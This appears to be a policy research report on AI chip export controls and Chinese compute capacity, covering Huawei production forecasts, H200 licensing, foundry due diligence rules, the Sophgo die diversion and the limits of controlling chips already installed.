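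Faster memory production would change the forecast most. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China's monthly wafer capacity for HBM grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12–18 million H100e in 2030. That is only 12–18% of what Nvidia may produce in 2028. Smuggled memory could also help, but Huawei would need to spend more than $40 billion on it in 2028 to reach 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers that much spending implausible.

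A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030 if it masters the most advanced chipmaking machines while American companies run short of power. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's forecast, because that forecast mostly stops at 2030.

Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's helps show who is ahead, but it is a poor measure of how much compute US rules leave out. One percent of Nvidia's 2028 output would be nearly 1 million H100e, about as much as Chinese companies now rent abroad. The optimistic scenario for 2030 would add at least three times China's current stock of compute in a single year.

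### Horinger

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of power for computing equipment in August 2026. Epoch AI says this is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That would give Colossus 2 nearly 1.2 million H100e, more than a quarter of the 4 million estimated for all of China.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at 19,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025 and 41,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI expects it to reach 104,000 by the end of December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

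These numbers are estimates by Epoch AI's analysts, not figures from Huawei. The analysts checked satellite images for spinning fans and water vapor on the cooling towers, estimated power from the cooling equipment, and combined this with company disclosures and the chips available at the time. They also assumed that about 76% of the rack space was in use, the reported rate for the area. This method can find a large site without help from the Chinese government, but it can't identify the customers. Smaller clusters inside ordinary data centers would also be harder to find this way.

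Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, before cooling. The cluster of Nvidia chips that ByteDance plans to rent in Malaysia would need about 0.8 kilowatts per H100e, including cooling. Measuring by power therefore overstates China's compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* cites a Chinese share of 11% in gigawatts, based on Epoch AI's ownership data.

Announcements of gigawatt sites in China need the same adjustment. Horinger's next planned building would hold about 270 H100e per megawatt, so a gigawatt site of that design would hold around 270,000 H100e. It would need about 560,000 Ascend 950DTs, more than the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

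### The American license for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into effect with its January 2026 policy of case-by-case review, which covers chips up to about the H200's level. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out the conditions. Besides the customer screening described earlier, an exporter must certify that:

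- the chip is already on sale in the United States;
- sales to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States;
- the order will not delay American customers or take factory capacity from their chips;
- no military or intelligence user will get access, even remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested each shipment.

The relaxed policy covers only direct exports from the United States, so chips from Taiwan must first pass through the US, where they incur a 25% tariff.

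The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the 50% cap would allow between 787,000 and 1 million H200s. It finds little public evidence that selling Nvidia's existing inventory would deprive American buyers. But factories for processors, memory and packaging were all fully booked, so making 100,000 new H200s could delay about 75,000 of the newer B200s, which together have 1.7 times as much computing power. On that reasoning, BIS should have refused licenses for newly made H200s, yet Nvidia had produced about 250,000 more by early March, apparently for Chinese customers.

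The paper also says 1 million H200s would give Chinese developers about four times the compute China could manufacture in 2026. That implies domestic output of roughly 250,000 H100e, while Epoch AI expects 880,000 from Huawei alone. By Epoch AI's estimate, the H200s would roughly match Huawei's production. The case for or against these sales therefore depends heavily on how many chips Huawei makes.

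### Few H200s have entered China

By May 2026, the US Commerce Department had cleared ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Nvidia hadn't delivered any, and the buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Chinese officials later told companies they could buy limited quantities for training, with total approvals reportedly below 200,000 chips.

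| Stage | H200s |
|---|---|
| Allowed under the US volume cap (IFP's estimate) | 787,000–1 million |
| Approved by the US for ten companies | Up to 750,000 |
| Stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Approved by China, as reported in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Known to have reached mainland companies | About 10,000 for each of several companies |

US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips stored there are already in China. The Chinese government decides whether to release them to mainland companies, which would gain about two-thirds as much compute as Huawei makes in all of 2026.

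On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the $2.4 billion may include products other than the H200. At the reported price of $27,000 per chip, it would buy at most about 89,000 H200s, so that quarter's sales can't account for most of the Hong Kong stockpile. Nvidia may have sold the rest earlier, or may still own some of it.

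Chinese companies can also buy cards that need no US license. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, mainly for running models, according to The Indian Express (*ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*). One source said buyers might receive only 5–10% of their orders. At 10%, they would receive about 300,000 cards. If the cards stay below the 4,800 TPP threshold, each is worth at most 0.3 H100e, and together they would add at most about 90,000 H100e.

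### Why China restricts imports it needs

China's leading models still depend on Nvidia chips for training, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud said in Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). But the government barred state-funded data centers from buying Nvidia's AI chips. In September 2025, China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to The Tech Portal's *China bars domestic companies from buying Nvidia AI chips citing security risks* (2025). Officials had already asked companies to justify using Nvidia's H20 instead of a Chinese chip.

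One motive is to create customers for Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese officials considered tying import permission to purchases of domestic chips. Officials also worry about hidden vulnerabilities in imported chips, and the American conditions add to that worry because every H200 has to stop in the United States on its way to China.

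McGuire thought China was almost certainly refusing weaker chips such as the H20 as a tactic to get better ones. That made sense in 2025, but the Chinese government has kept out most H200s since the United States approved them. It might now be holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but a lasting wish to rely less on American technology is a simpler explanation.

The policy isn't entirely consistent. The regulator told companies to stop buying one card, but some of them have now ordered millions of RTX PRO 5500s, which perform about as well. Either the earlier instruction has lapsed or the companies expect an exception.

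### What Chinese authorities can see and shut down

Commercial data centers and cloud companies in China need a telecom license from the industry ministry or its provincial offices, which can withdraw it. China's 2022 law against telecom and online fraud also requires companies to obtain real identity information from anyone who rents cloud services or server space. Under the Cybersecurity Law, network operators must keep logs for at least six months and assist the police and state security agencies.

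The rules for model developers mostly concern the content their products show the public. Since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service in China must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. These rules don't cover models that a company never offers to the public, and they set no threshold for training compute. They also don't require anyone to report a large training run in advance, though an official could ask a cloud company who rented 10,000 chips last month.

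The government also plans where data centers go. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the government aimed for 300 exaflops of computing capacity in 2025 under a national program called "East Data, West Computing". The program counts 32-bit operations, so its target doesn't convert directly into H100e. In 2023 China had 633 large and very large data centers. Officials also follow progress at individual sites closely. For example, a local government announced the completion filing for one of Horinger's buildings.

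American rules have little force inside China. Blablová and Rahman say that US export controls effectively blacklist Chinese AI chips anywhere in the world, so a foreign company that uses them risks American sanctions. That risk can discourage a data center operator in Malaysia from buying Huawei's Ascend chips, but Huawei itself is already under sanctions and runs more than 100,000 of its own chips at Horinger. The H200 licenses restrict who may use the chips, but once the chips are in China, the US government has to rely mainly on what the buyer reports.

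Whether this pool counts as controlled depends on who is using it. For a company like Alibaba, the Chinese government's control is tight. Officials can block its imports, tell it which chips to use for which work, and have its orders cancelled, and no other government gives it comparable protection. But their aims differ from those of the US export rules. They want to build up the domestic chip industry and control the content AI products produce, and they have no reason to deny compute to a Chinese laboratory just because it is building a more capable model.

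The only outside controls on the Chinese state and its military are limits on what they can import or make. Some smaller buyers get around even China's own import limits. People familiar with the trade told Reuters that intermediaries have brought in small quantities of H200s by indirect routes, and by the end of October a server with eight of them cost about $900,000 on the mainland, three times the price a year earlier. Universities and organizations with military ties have also looked for H200s on the grey market, sometimes through public tenders that officials could read. The government may tolerate these purchases, so they are weak evidence about whether it could find a buyer it wanted to stop.

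## Controls on chip factories and what they cannot reach

China is short of memory and good processors largely because of rules on factories and the machines inside them. Anyone with land, electricity and money can build a data center, and hundreds of companies in dozens of countries have, but only a handful of companies can make the main parts of an AI chip. A few governments can therefore influence nearly all AI chip production, even though most countries don't regulate computing in data centers at all.

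### Where production is concentrated

A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), so a customer that one manufacturer turns away can't simply pay another company to start making chips. Repeated cycles of shortage and oversupply have cut the number of significant memory chip producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three.

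Governments can regulate factories in their own territory. The United States can also use the foreign direct product rule to control chips made abroad, because advanced factories everywhere depend on American machines and software.

| Step | Companies and approximate share | Governments | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML makes all the most advanced type; Nikon and Canon also make older types | Netherlands, Japan, US | Export licenses in all three countries |
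| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, 90% | Taiwan, US | US foundry due diligence rule |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix and Samsung, four-fifths together; Micron, one-fifth | South Korea, US | US license for HBM going to China |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, for nearly all high-end AI chips | Taiwan, US | US foundry due diligence rule |

#### Lithography and other machines

A lithography machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns. It has never shipped one to China, because the Dutch government controls their export. Chinese factories use older machines, and exporting the more capable of these now requires a Dutch or Japanese license too.

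In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to more equipment for making chips below 16 nanometers (nm), apparently to match Dutch and Japanese restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nanometer figures label generations of chipmaking, with smaller numbers for newer ones. BIS went further in December 2024. US law now covers a foreign-made machine if it contains even one US-origin chip, and BIS presumes that every machine does, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. The most sensitive machines need a license to go anywhere in China. Most others need one only if they are going to companies that BIS has specially marked on its Entity List. There were initially 16 such companies, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*.

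This would cover almost every chipmaking machine in the world, but BIS exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and some 30 other countries. ASML's shipments therefore depend mainly on the Dutch government. BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule lists no changes to the equipment controls.

BIS enforced the existing controls in 2026 by fining Applied Materials $252 million. The company had partly built machines in Massachusetts, finished them in South Korea and sent them to SMIC, China's leading foundry (a factory that makes chips other companies design). Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* reports that the company believed the Korean work took the machines outside US rules, but BIS disagreed. The last violation was in July 2022, three and a half years before the fine. The settlement also included two audits and a suspended export ban, but it does not remove the machines from SMIC's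 factories, where they can keep making wafers for years.

#### Fabrication, memory and packaging

TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia's, AMD's, Google's and Amazon's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that TSMC has 85–95% of world capacity at 5 nm and below. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce. Most of its factories are in Taiwan, but one in Arizona now makes 4 nm chips. TSMC plans five more factories there, which would put more production directly under US law.

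The memory shares in the table are rough. In one quarter of 2025, Micron earned nearly $2 billion from HBM, in a world market that Epoch AI estimates at $9.5 billion for that quarter. Nearly all the rest went to the two Korean companies. Memory makers can't easily expand HBM production, because a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Since December 2024, BIS has required a license to send HBM to China, even if a Korean factory made it.

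Packaging joins the processor and the HBM in a single unit. TSMC is expanding capacity for its packaging method, CoWoS, much faster than it can expand its chip factories. Epoch AI collects industry estimates that put CoWoS capacity at about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 70,000 at the end of 2025 and 100,000 at the end of 2026. Packaging is therefore probably the easiest of the four steps for another company or country to copy.

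### TSMC's dies in Huawei's chips

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips and found TSMC-made dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits. US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC since 2020, so another customer must have placed the order.

That customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. In a letter to BIS on 6 August 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), called it a front company for Huawei. TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, which ordered them as if for its own products and then passed them on to Huawei. Moolenaar says Huawei obtained "millions" of dies this way in 2023 and 2024.

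He gives no exact number, but even two million dies could make a million 910Cs, since each contains two. At the 910C's speed, that is about 770,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e for all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025. The real contribution was smaller if many dies failed during packaging, and larger if Huawei received three million. Many of these chips are already in the earlier count of Chinese-designed chips, so adding them to China's total again would count them twice.

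Huawei could use the dies only because it also had foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The memory controls would have limited the damage from the failure at TSMC if they had taken effect before Chinese firms stockpiled HBM.

TSMC faces a possible penalty of $1 billion, which it had not paid when Moolenaar wrote. The penalty would be twice the value of the wafers, the same ratio as in the Applied Materials case, but less than TSMC earned in an average week at the end of 2025 from its 3 nm and 5 nm wafers alone. The company is probably more worried about losing access to American machines and customers. Moolenaar says TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

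### The foundry due diligence rule

Before 2025, foundries mostly had to trust what designers told them about a chip. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* that foundries had great difficulty detecting false claims about performance. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given them warning signs to look for, such as a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

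BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why these signs weren't enough:

- A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can still exceed the performance threshold for export controls.
- A customer can take the dies to another company, which packages them into a more powerful product.
- Contracts may forbid the foundry to examine the design, and performance is hard to judge from a design file anyway.

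The new rule put the burden of proof on the industry. If a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made with a 16 nm, 14 nm or newer process, BIS presumes that it is a controlled data center chip. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) lists three ways to overcome the presumption:

1. An "approved" or "authorized" designer attests that the chip is below the performance threshold.
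2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and verifies the number of transistors.
3. A packaging company approved by BIS does the packaging and verifies the number.

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors, well below the H100's 80 billion. BIS chose this test because a foundry knows which process it used and can confirm the transistor count with the packager, so it doesn't have to trust the customer on either point.

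Attestation depends on the designer's honesty, so BIS allows only approved and authorized designers to use it. An approved designer has applied to BIS and passed a review. An authorized designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or a country on either of two US lists of partners (Country Groups A:1 and A:5), has no parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and supplies information that the foundry passes on to BIS. Authorization is meant to be temporary. BIS has extended the deadline to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer can count as authorized only if it has applied, and only for 180 days.

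Under this rule, TSMC would have needed a license to ship unpackaged dies to Sophgo, whatever Sophgo said about them. A better-hidden front company could still try to pass as an authorized designer by setting up in a partner country with a nominee owner. It would have to deceive BIS as well as the foundry, because the foundry reports the company's details to BIS.

For a year and a half, it was unclear whether the due diligence rule still applied, because its worldwide license requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. Moolenaar wrote that, as far as he knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the due diligence rule, but he feared that some might stop. In July 2026, C4ADS listed unresolved screening requirements for overseas chip factories among the gaps in US controls.

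### How the November 2026 rule tightened it

The remote access rule settled this question in one of the ways Moolenaar had proposed, by adding a separate license requirement to section 744.23 of the EAR. According to National Law Review, the requirement applies regardless of destination when the designer of a controlled chip is neither approved nor authorized.

BIS also removed the second and third ways to overcome the presumption for chips from some designers. Foundries and packagers can no longer clear a chip by verifying its transistor count if its designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in a country in Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in one of the five newly listed countries.

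Suppose a Malaysian start-up designs a small 12 nm chip for security cameras. Before November, an approved Korean packager could confirm that the chip had few transistors, and the foundry could ship it without a license. That confirmation no longer counts, and the start-up can't become an authorized designer because Malaysia isn't on the partner lists. Unless BIS approves the start-up, the foundry needs a license.

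The Korean journalist 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS wanted to stop Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia from splitting an AI processor into pieces below the transistor limit and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. 이 gives no example of a company that succeeded. He or she expects the closure of the faster route to hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers, which had used it for smaller foreign designers. Six of the world's 24 approved packagers are Korean.

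The effects go well beyond AI chips because phones, televisions and cars also use chips made with 16 nm and 14 nm processes, which are about a decade old. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers within days (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorized, so those without approval also face immediate disruption.

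A broad rule like this is harder to evade, but it gives Chinese designers of ordinary chips a strong reason to move their orders to SMIC. At first these designers may compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited capacity, which would hurt Huawei. Over several years, their money would help SMIC expand.

### What control at the factory can decide

Factory controls can limit how many advanced chips exist and who receives them first. Keeping EUV lithography machines out of a country limits how many good processors its factories can make, and restricting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many of those processors become finished AI chips. A rule applied to TSMC can prevent a chip designer from getting chips at all.

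These controls cost manufacturers less during a shortage. CNAS reports that in March 2026, when it was unclear whether Nvidia could sell H200s to China, the company moved some of its TSMC capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and others had already ordered. Nvidia and TSMC lost little because other buyers were waiting. In a glut, TSMC would have to leave machines idle, and both companies would have more reason to fight the rules. TSMC expects supply to catch up with demand in 2027, although the head of SK Hynix thinks the memory shortage could last until 2030.

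National Law Review describes three ways a Chinese company could get advanced computing power: renting chips abroad, having them diverted through another country, or designing its own and having a foreign foundry make them. The foundry rules deal only with the third. An Nvidia chip smuggled into China passed every check at TSMC, because Nvidia was entitled to have it made.

### One chip from wafer to rented hour

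In this example, TSMC makes an Nvidia B200 in Taiwan, and a Japanese cloud company buys it for a data center in Osaka. The manufacturing times below come from Epoch AI, and the installation time is King's estimate.

| Stage | Approximate timing | Who checks what |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC finishes the wafer | Start | TSMC checks the designer's status |
| Testing and cutting into dies | 1–4 weeks | No further check |
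| Packaging with HBM, then final tests | Chip ready for sale after about 10 weeks | No further check for an approved designer |
| Assembly into a server and export to Japan | Some weeks later | The supplier checks the destination, the buyer's parent and the data center's tenants |
| Installation | Another 3–6 months | None |
| First rented hour | 6–9 months after the start | The cloud company makes its own checks |
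| New tenant or resale | Any time in the following years | The owner must work out whether it needs a license |

The last enforceable check comes when the finished server is exported, because until then a company that depends on American technology has the chip and can refuse to deliver it. A supplier needs no license to deliver the server to a data center in Texas, so in that case the last check that US export rules require is TSMC's check on the chip's designer.

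Some duties continue after delivery. The Japanese company needs a license if it starts giving a Chinese customer remote access above the threshold, or if it sells the server to someone in Shanghai. But it already has the chip, so it can break the rule and face the consequences later. BIS threatens "future export restrictions" against data centers that keep serving Chinese customers without a license, but these matter mainly to a company that wants more chips.

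A newly formed tenant with no Chinese owner may face no government check. A chip that runs continuously for three years supplies about 26,000 hours of computing. Nobody at the factory can know who will rent those hours, or whether the chip will still be in Osaka in the third year.

Those later years matter because old chips remain valuable. Computing normally gets cheaper as hardware improves, but CNAS cites data showing that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier. Owners therefore have good reason to keep old chips running or resell them.

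### Can factory controls make up for gaps elsewhere?

Supporters of factory control can argue that BIS can watch one foundry and three memory makers much more closely than thousands of data centers. Smuggled and rented chips also come from a supply that the United States and its partners control, so a buyer who loses access to them can't easily replace them. As world production grows, a given leak matters less. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 made up about 3% of the world's compute at that time and less than 2% by September 2026. Moolenaar calls the requirements for foundries indispensable to keeping a lead over China.

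The Sophgo case weakens this argument. When nearly all production goes through one company, one failed customer check can release as much computing power as years of smuggling. The new rule makes the same deception much harder, but BIS still relies on designers to be honest in some cases and on TSMC to recognise a false customer.

Critics also expect the controls to weaken as China builds its own supply. Epoch AI's forecast suggests that Huawei's production will grow slowly relative to Nvidia's. But Huawei would not need TSMC or a Korean memory factory to produce the nearly 1 million H100e that Epoch AI expects from it in 2028. Equipment controls can slow the growth of Chinese production, but they cannot determine who receives the chips.

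They also object that factory controls do nothing about chips already sold. Even if every foundry followed the rules perfectly from January 2027, the roughly 40 million H100e sold by September 2026 could be rented, resold or stolen as easily as before. Slower production would also make those chips more valuable. CNAS supports strong controls on memory but also wants chips that can verify their location, so it doesn't treat control over production as enough.

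Much of the disagreement arises because people have different users in mind. If the aim is to keep Chinese companies from matching the largest American ones, factory controls can achieve most of that, and a few hundred thousand smuggled or rented chips are tolerable. They are not tolerable if the aim is to prevent a dangerous use that needs only a few thousand chips, because the world already produces many times that number. Stricter checks at TSMC also would not stop a criminal group from renting one eight-chip server.

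## Chips exported before the rules applied

Export controls apply when someone ships, resells or transfers a chip, so buyers can keep the chips they already have when a new control takes effect. Since 2022, the United States has four times closed a lawful route by which Chinese companies got AI compute. The compute they obtained before those closures totals roughly 1.2–1.4 million H100 equivalents, or about 3% of all compute sold worldwide by September 2026.

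### What buyers had before each control

| Control | Lawful until then | Amount supplied |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Selling A100s to China | No separate figure |
| October 2023 | Selling A800s and H800s to China | Perhaps 200,000–400,000 H100e, including the A100s |
| April 2025 | Selling H20s to China | About 220,000 H100e, for almost $18 billion |
| November 2026 | Renting chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies | About 800,000 H100e |

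The 2022 control applied to chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS dropped the test for link speed, which brought both models under control, and Nvidia designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly.

There seems to be no public count of the A100s, A800s and H800s in China, but subtraction gives a rough estimate of their combined computing power. Epoch AI reports that the known smuggling cases total 282,000 H100e, about a quarter of the compute China had bought lawfully or made itself by the end of 2025. That puts lawful imports and domestic production at about 1.1 million H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Huawei's chips supplied 710,000 of this, which leaves about 420,000 for lawful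 imports, or 200,000 without the H20s. Subtracting the H20s from the earlier estimate of 600,000 H100e for all lawful imports would instead leave 380,000. Both results may miss A100s sold in 2020 and 2021, because Epoch AI's sales totals start in 2022.

The H20 figure is more certain, but it understates what the chips can do. An H20 performs about 15% as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so 220,000 H100e is nearly 1.5 million H20s, at about $12,000 each. But an H20 reads its memory about a fifth faster than an H100, which helps when running models. China's H20s have about as much total memory bandwidth as 1.75 million H100s.

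The United States lifted its H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports, so later sales probably added little. AMD also had a chip for the Chinese market, the MI308. According to You et al., it is unclear whether AMD shipped many of them before the April 2025 control, which led the company to take an $800 million charge.

The largest build-up came before the November 2026 rule. In October, the Institute for Progress estimated that rentals abroad would supply about 24% of China's compute by the end of the year, with about three-quarters of that in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. That is about 830,000 H100e in the region, out of the institute's total of 4.6 million.

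Malaysia imported about $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025). At the manufacturers' prices in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases, that amount would buy 260,000–360,000 H100e. Some buyers may have been stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to apply from May 2025. Some of the chips have left Malaysia. TrendForce reports that the chips' final destination is unclear because Nvidia records revenue by billing location.

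BIS gave buyers much less time to stock up in November 2026, when it published the new rule's text three days before it took effect. WilmerHale notes that shipments already on their way could go ahead under the old rules if they finished within 30 days, so a few more chips could arrive without a license until about 19 December.

### How fast old chips lose their share

If every chip stays in use, the share of the world's compute that is more than *k* years old equals the total sold up to *k* years ago divided by the total sold up to now. On the current trend, the total grows 2.5-fold a year, and the share becomes:

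share older than *k* years = 2.5^−*k*

This gives 40% after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three.

Growth has not been perfectly steady. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which would mean only a third of it was more than a year old at the end of that year. If growth slowed, older chips would make up a larger share. On the 2.5-fold trend, companies were selling about 37 million H100e a year by September 2026. If sales stayed at that level, chips sold by September 2026 would still make up 52% of the total a year later, 35% after two years and 27% after three.

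#### Failed and retired chips

There is little public evidence on how long AI chips last. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty chips or chip memory interrupted training on 16,384 H100s roughly 200 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, that would mean losing 8–9% of the chips a year, but a restart or repair fixes many faults. Large cloud companies have generally spread the cost of servers over five or six years in their accounts. These periods are estimates, and a chip can keep working after its owner has written it off.

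Owners also have reason to keep old chips because demand for them remains strong. Smugglers were allegedly still moving A100s into China in January 2025, more than four years after Nvidia released them.

If a constant fraction *s* of chips survives each year, the formula becomes (*s* ÷ 2.5)^*k*. With 9% losses a year, *s* is 0.91, and the shares fall to 36%, 13% and 5%. If no chips fail but every owner retires them at exactly five years, the shares are 39%, 15% and 5%. Neither correction changes the shares much, because most of the world's chips are too new to have worn out.

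Losses matter more for a group of chips that nobody replaces. The next table tracks China's H20s from the month of the export control, assuming 9% annual losses and 2.5-fold growth in the world total.

| End of April | Compute sold worldwide (H100e) | H20s still working (H100e) | H20s as a share of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11 million | 220,000 | 2.0% |
| 2026 | 27 million | 200,000 | 0.7% |
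| 2027 | 68 million | 182,000 | 0.3% |
| 2028 | 170 million | 166,000 | 0.1% |

Over three years, the H20s' share of the world's compute falls by about 95%, but they lose only a quarter of their capacity, even at an assumed failure rate that is probably too high.

### Keeping pace and fixed needs

A company can't keep up with the leading AI developers using only old chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so it more than triples each year. In June 2025 the largest had 300,000 H100 equivalents. On this trend, if its owner bought no more chips, it would have 30% of the leader's capacity after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three. To keep up, a company would need about 70% of its compute to come from chips bought within the past year. A control that stops new purchases therefore quickly hurts such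 a company, however many chips it already has.

An owner whose needs stay fixed loses much less. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 5,000 A100s perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about six months. They could do this in 2021 and will still be able to in 2028 if the owner replaces the chips that fail. If better training methods halve the number of operations needed for a given result, the same cluster will achieve that result in three months. Running a finished model can be even less demanding. In the summer of 2024, Amazon ran its shopping chatbot, Rufus, on 80,000 of its first-generation Trainium chips, each about a quarter as powerful as its successor.

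Electricity is the main reason to retire a working chip. An A100, which draws up to 400 watts, uses roughly three times as much power per operation as a B200. A cloud company with a limited grid connection will eventually want that power for newer chips. It may then sell the old ones, perhaps to a buyer with spare electricity and no need for the latest hardware.

### Legal tools that reach installed chips

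#### Resale and change of use

US export law can require a license when the owner of a chip sells it or changes what it is used for. The new requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries covers transfers within each country as well as shipments to it. A Malaysian company now needs a US license to sell its installed H100s to a Malaysian competitor. It can sell them to Microsoft's local subsidiary without a license if it reports the sale to BIS. This favors American buyers if local data center projects run out of money and have to sell their chips.

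A data center also needs a license before it starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold in the remote access rule, but some owners may not know this. Suppliers must warn recipients only in transactions on or after 19 November 2026, according to National Law Review, so nobody had to warn companies that already had chips.

These requirements do not affect an operator that keeps its chips and its tenants. If an operator breaks them, BIS has to detect the violation before it can act. A sale may come to light when the new owner asks Nvidia for support, but a new tenant can start using the chips without any physical sign.

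#### Servicing, software and spare parts

The EAR's General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to use, store, sell or service an item they know was exported in violation of the rules. This could bar operators from running a cluster of illegally exported chips and Nvidia from repairing it. However, BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 allows bona fide data center operators whose activities comply with the EAR to keep using, storing, disposing of and servicing their chips "until further notice", according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

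If BIS withdrew that assurance, operators with a majority Chinese tenant would be most at risk, because BIS reads the 2023 headquarters test as having required a license for their chips all along. The prohibition wouldn't reach chips that were exported lawfully, such as the A100s that China bought before October 2022.

The remote access rule also covers software and technology associated with the chips, so a supplier may need a license to send them to a data center with large Chinese tenants. The rule probably doesn't stop ordinary driver updates, because the EAR generally exclude software that anyone can download. An operator can also keep using the version it already has.

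Spare parts give BIS more influence, since a replacement chip is a new export. But a site with 10,000 H100s would still have about 7,500 after three years, even if 9% of its chips failed each year and it could replace none of them. At that rate, the site would take most of a decade to lose half its chips.

#### The 90-day period

Data center operators whose Chinese tenants were already over the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a license. They can apply for one, cut those tenants back to the threshold, or continue without one and risk the export restrictions that BIS has threatened. If an operator drops the tenants, the chips stay where they are and other customers can rent them.

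Applying carries its own risk, because it reveals to BIS that the operator has been serving a Chinese company. If that company uses more than half of the site's compute, applying may also amount to admitting a violation of the 2023 rule. An operator whose Chinese tenant uses most of the compute, and who has no plans to expand, may decide that it is safer not to apply.

The rule is also more lenient for existing tenants than for new ones. An operator that signs its first large Chinese tenant in December 2026 without a license violates the EAR immediately, while one that has served the same tenant since 2024 risks only future restrictions.

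#### An operator that needs no more chips

| Tool | Operator that wants more chips | Operator that needs none |
|---|---|---|
| License for resale or a new use | Strong, because BIS can refuse the next order | No effect until it sells or signs a new tenant, and then BIS has to notice |
| Ban on using or servicing illegally exported chips | Strong, but BIS isn't using it widely | Moderate if Nvidia or an American lender is involved, otherwise weak |
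| Refusing replacement chips | Strong | Slow, at a few percent of capacity a year |
| 90-day license for existing Chinese tenants | Strong | Weak without help from the host government |

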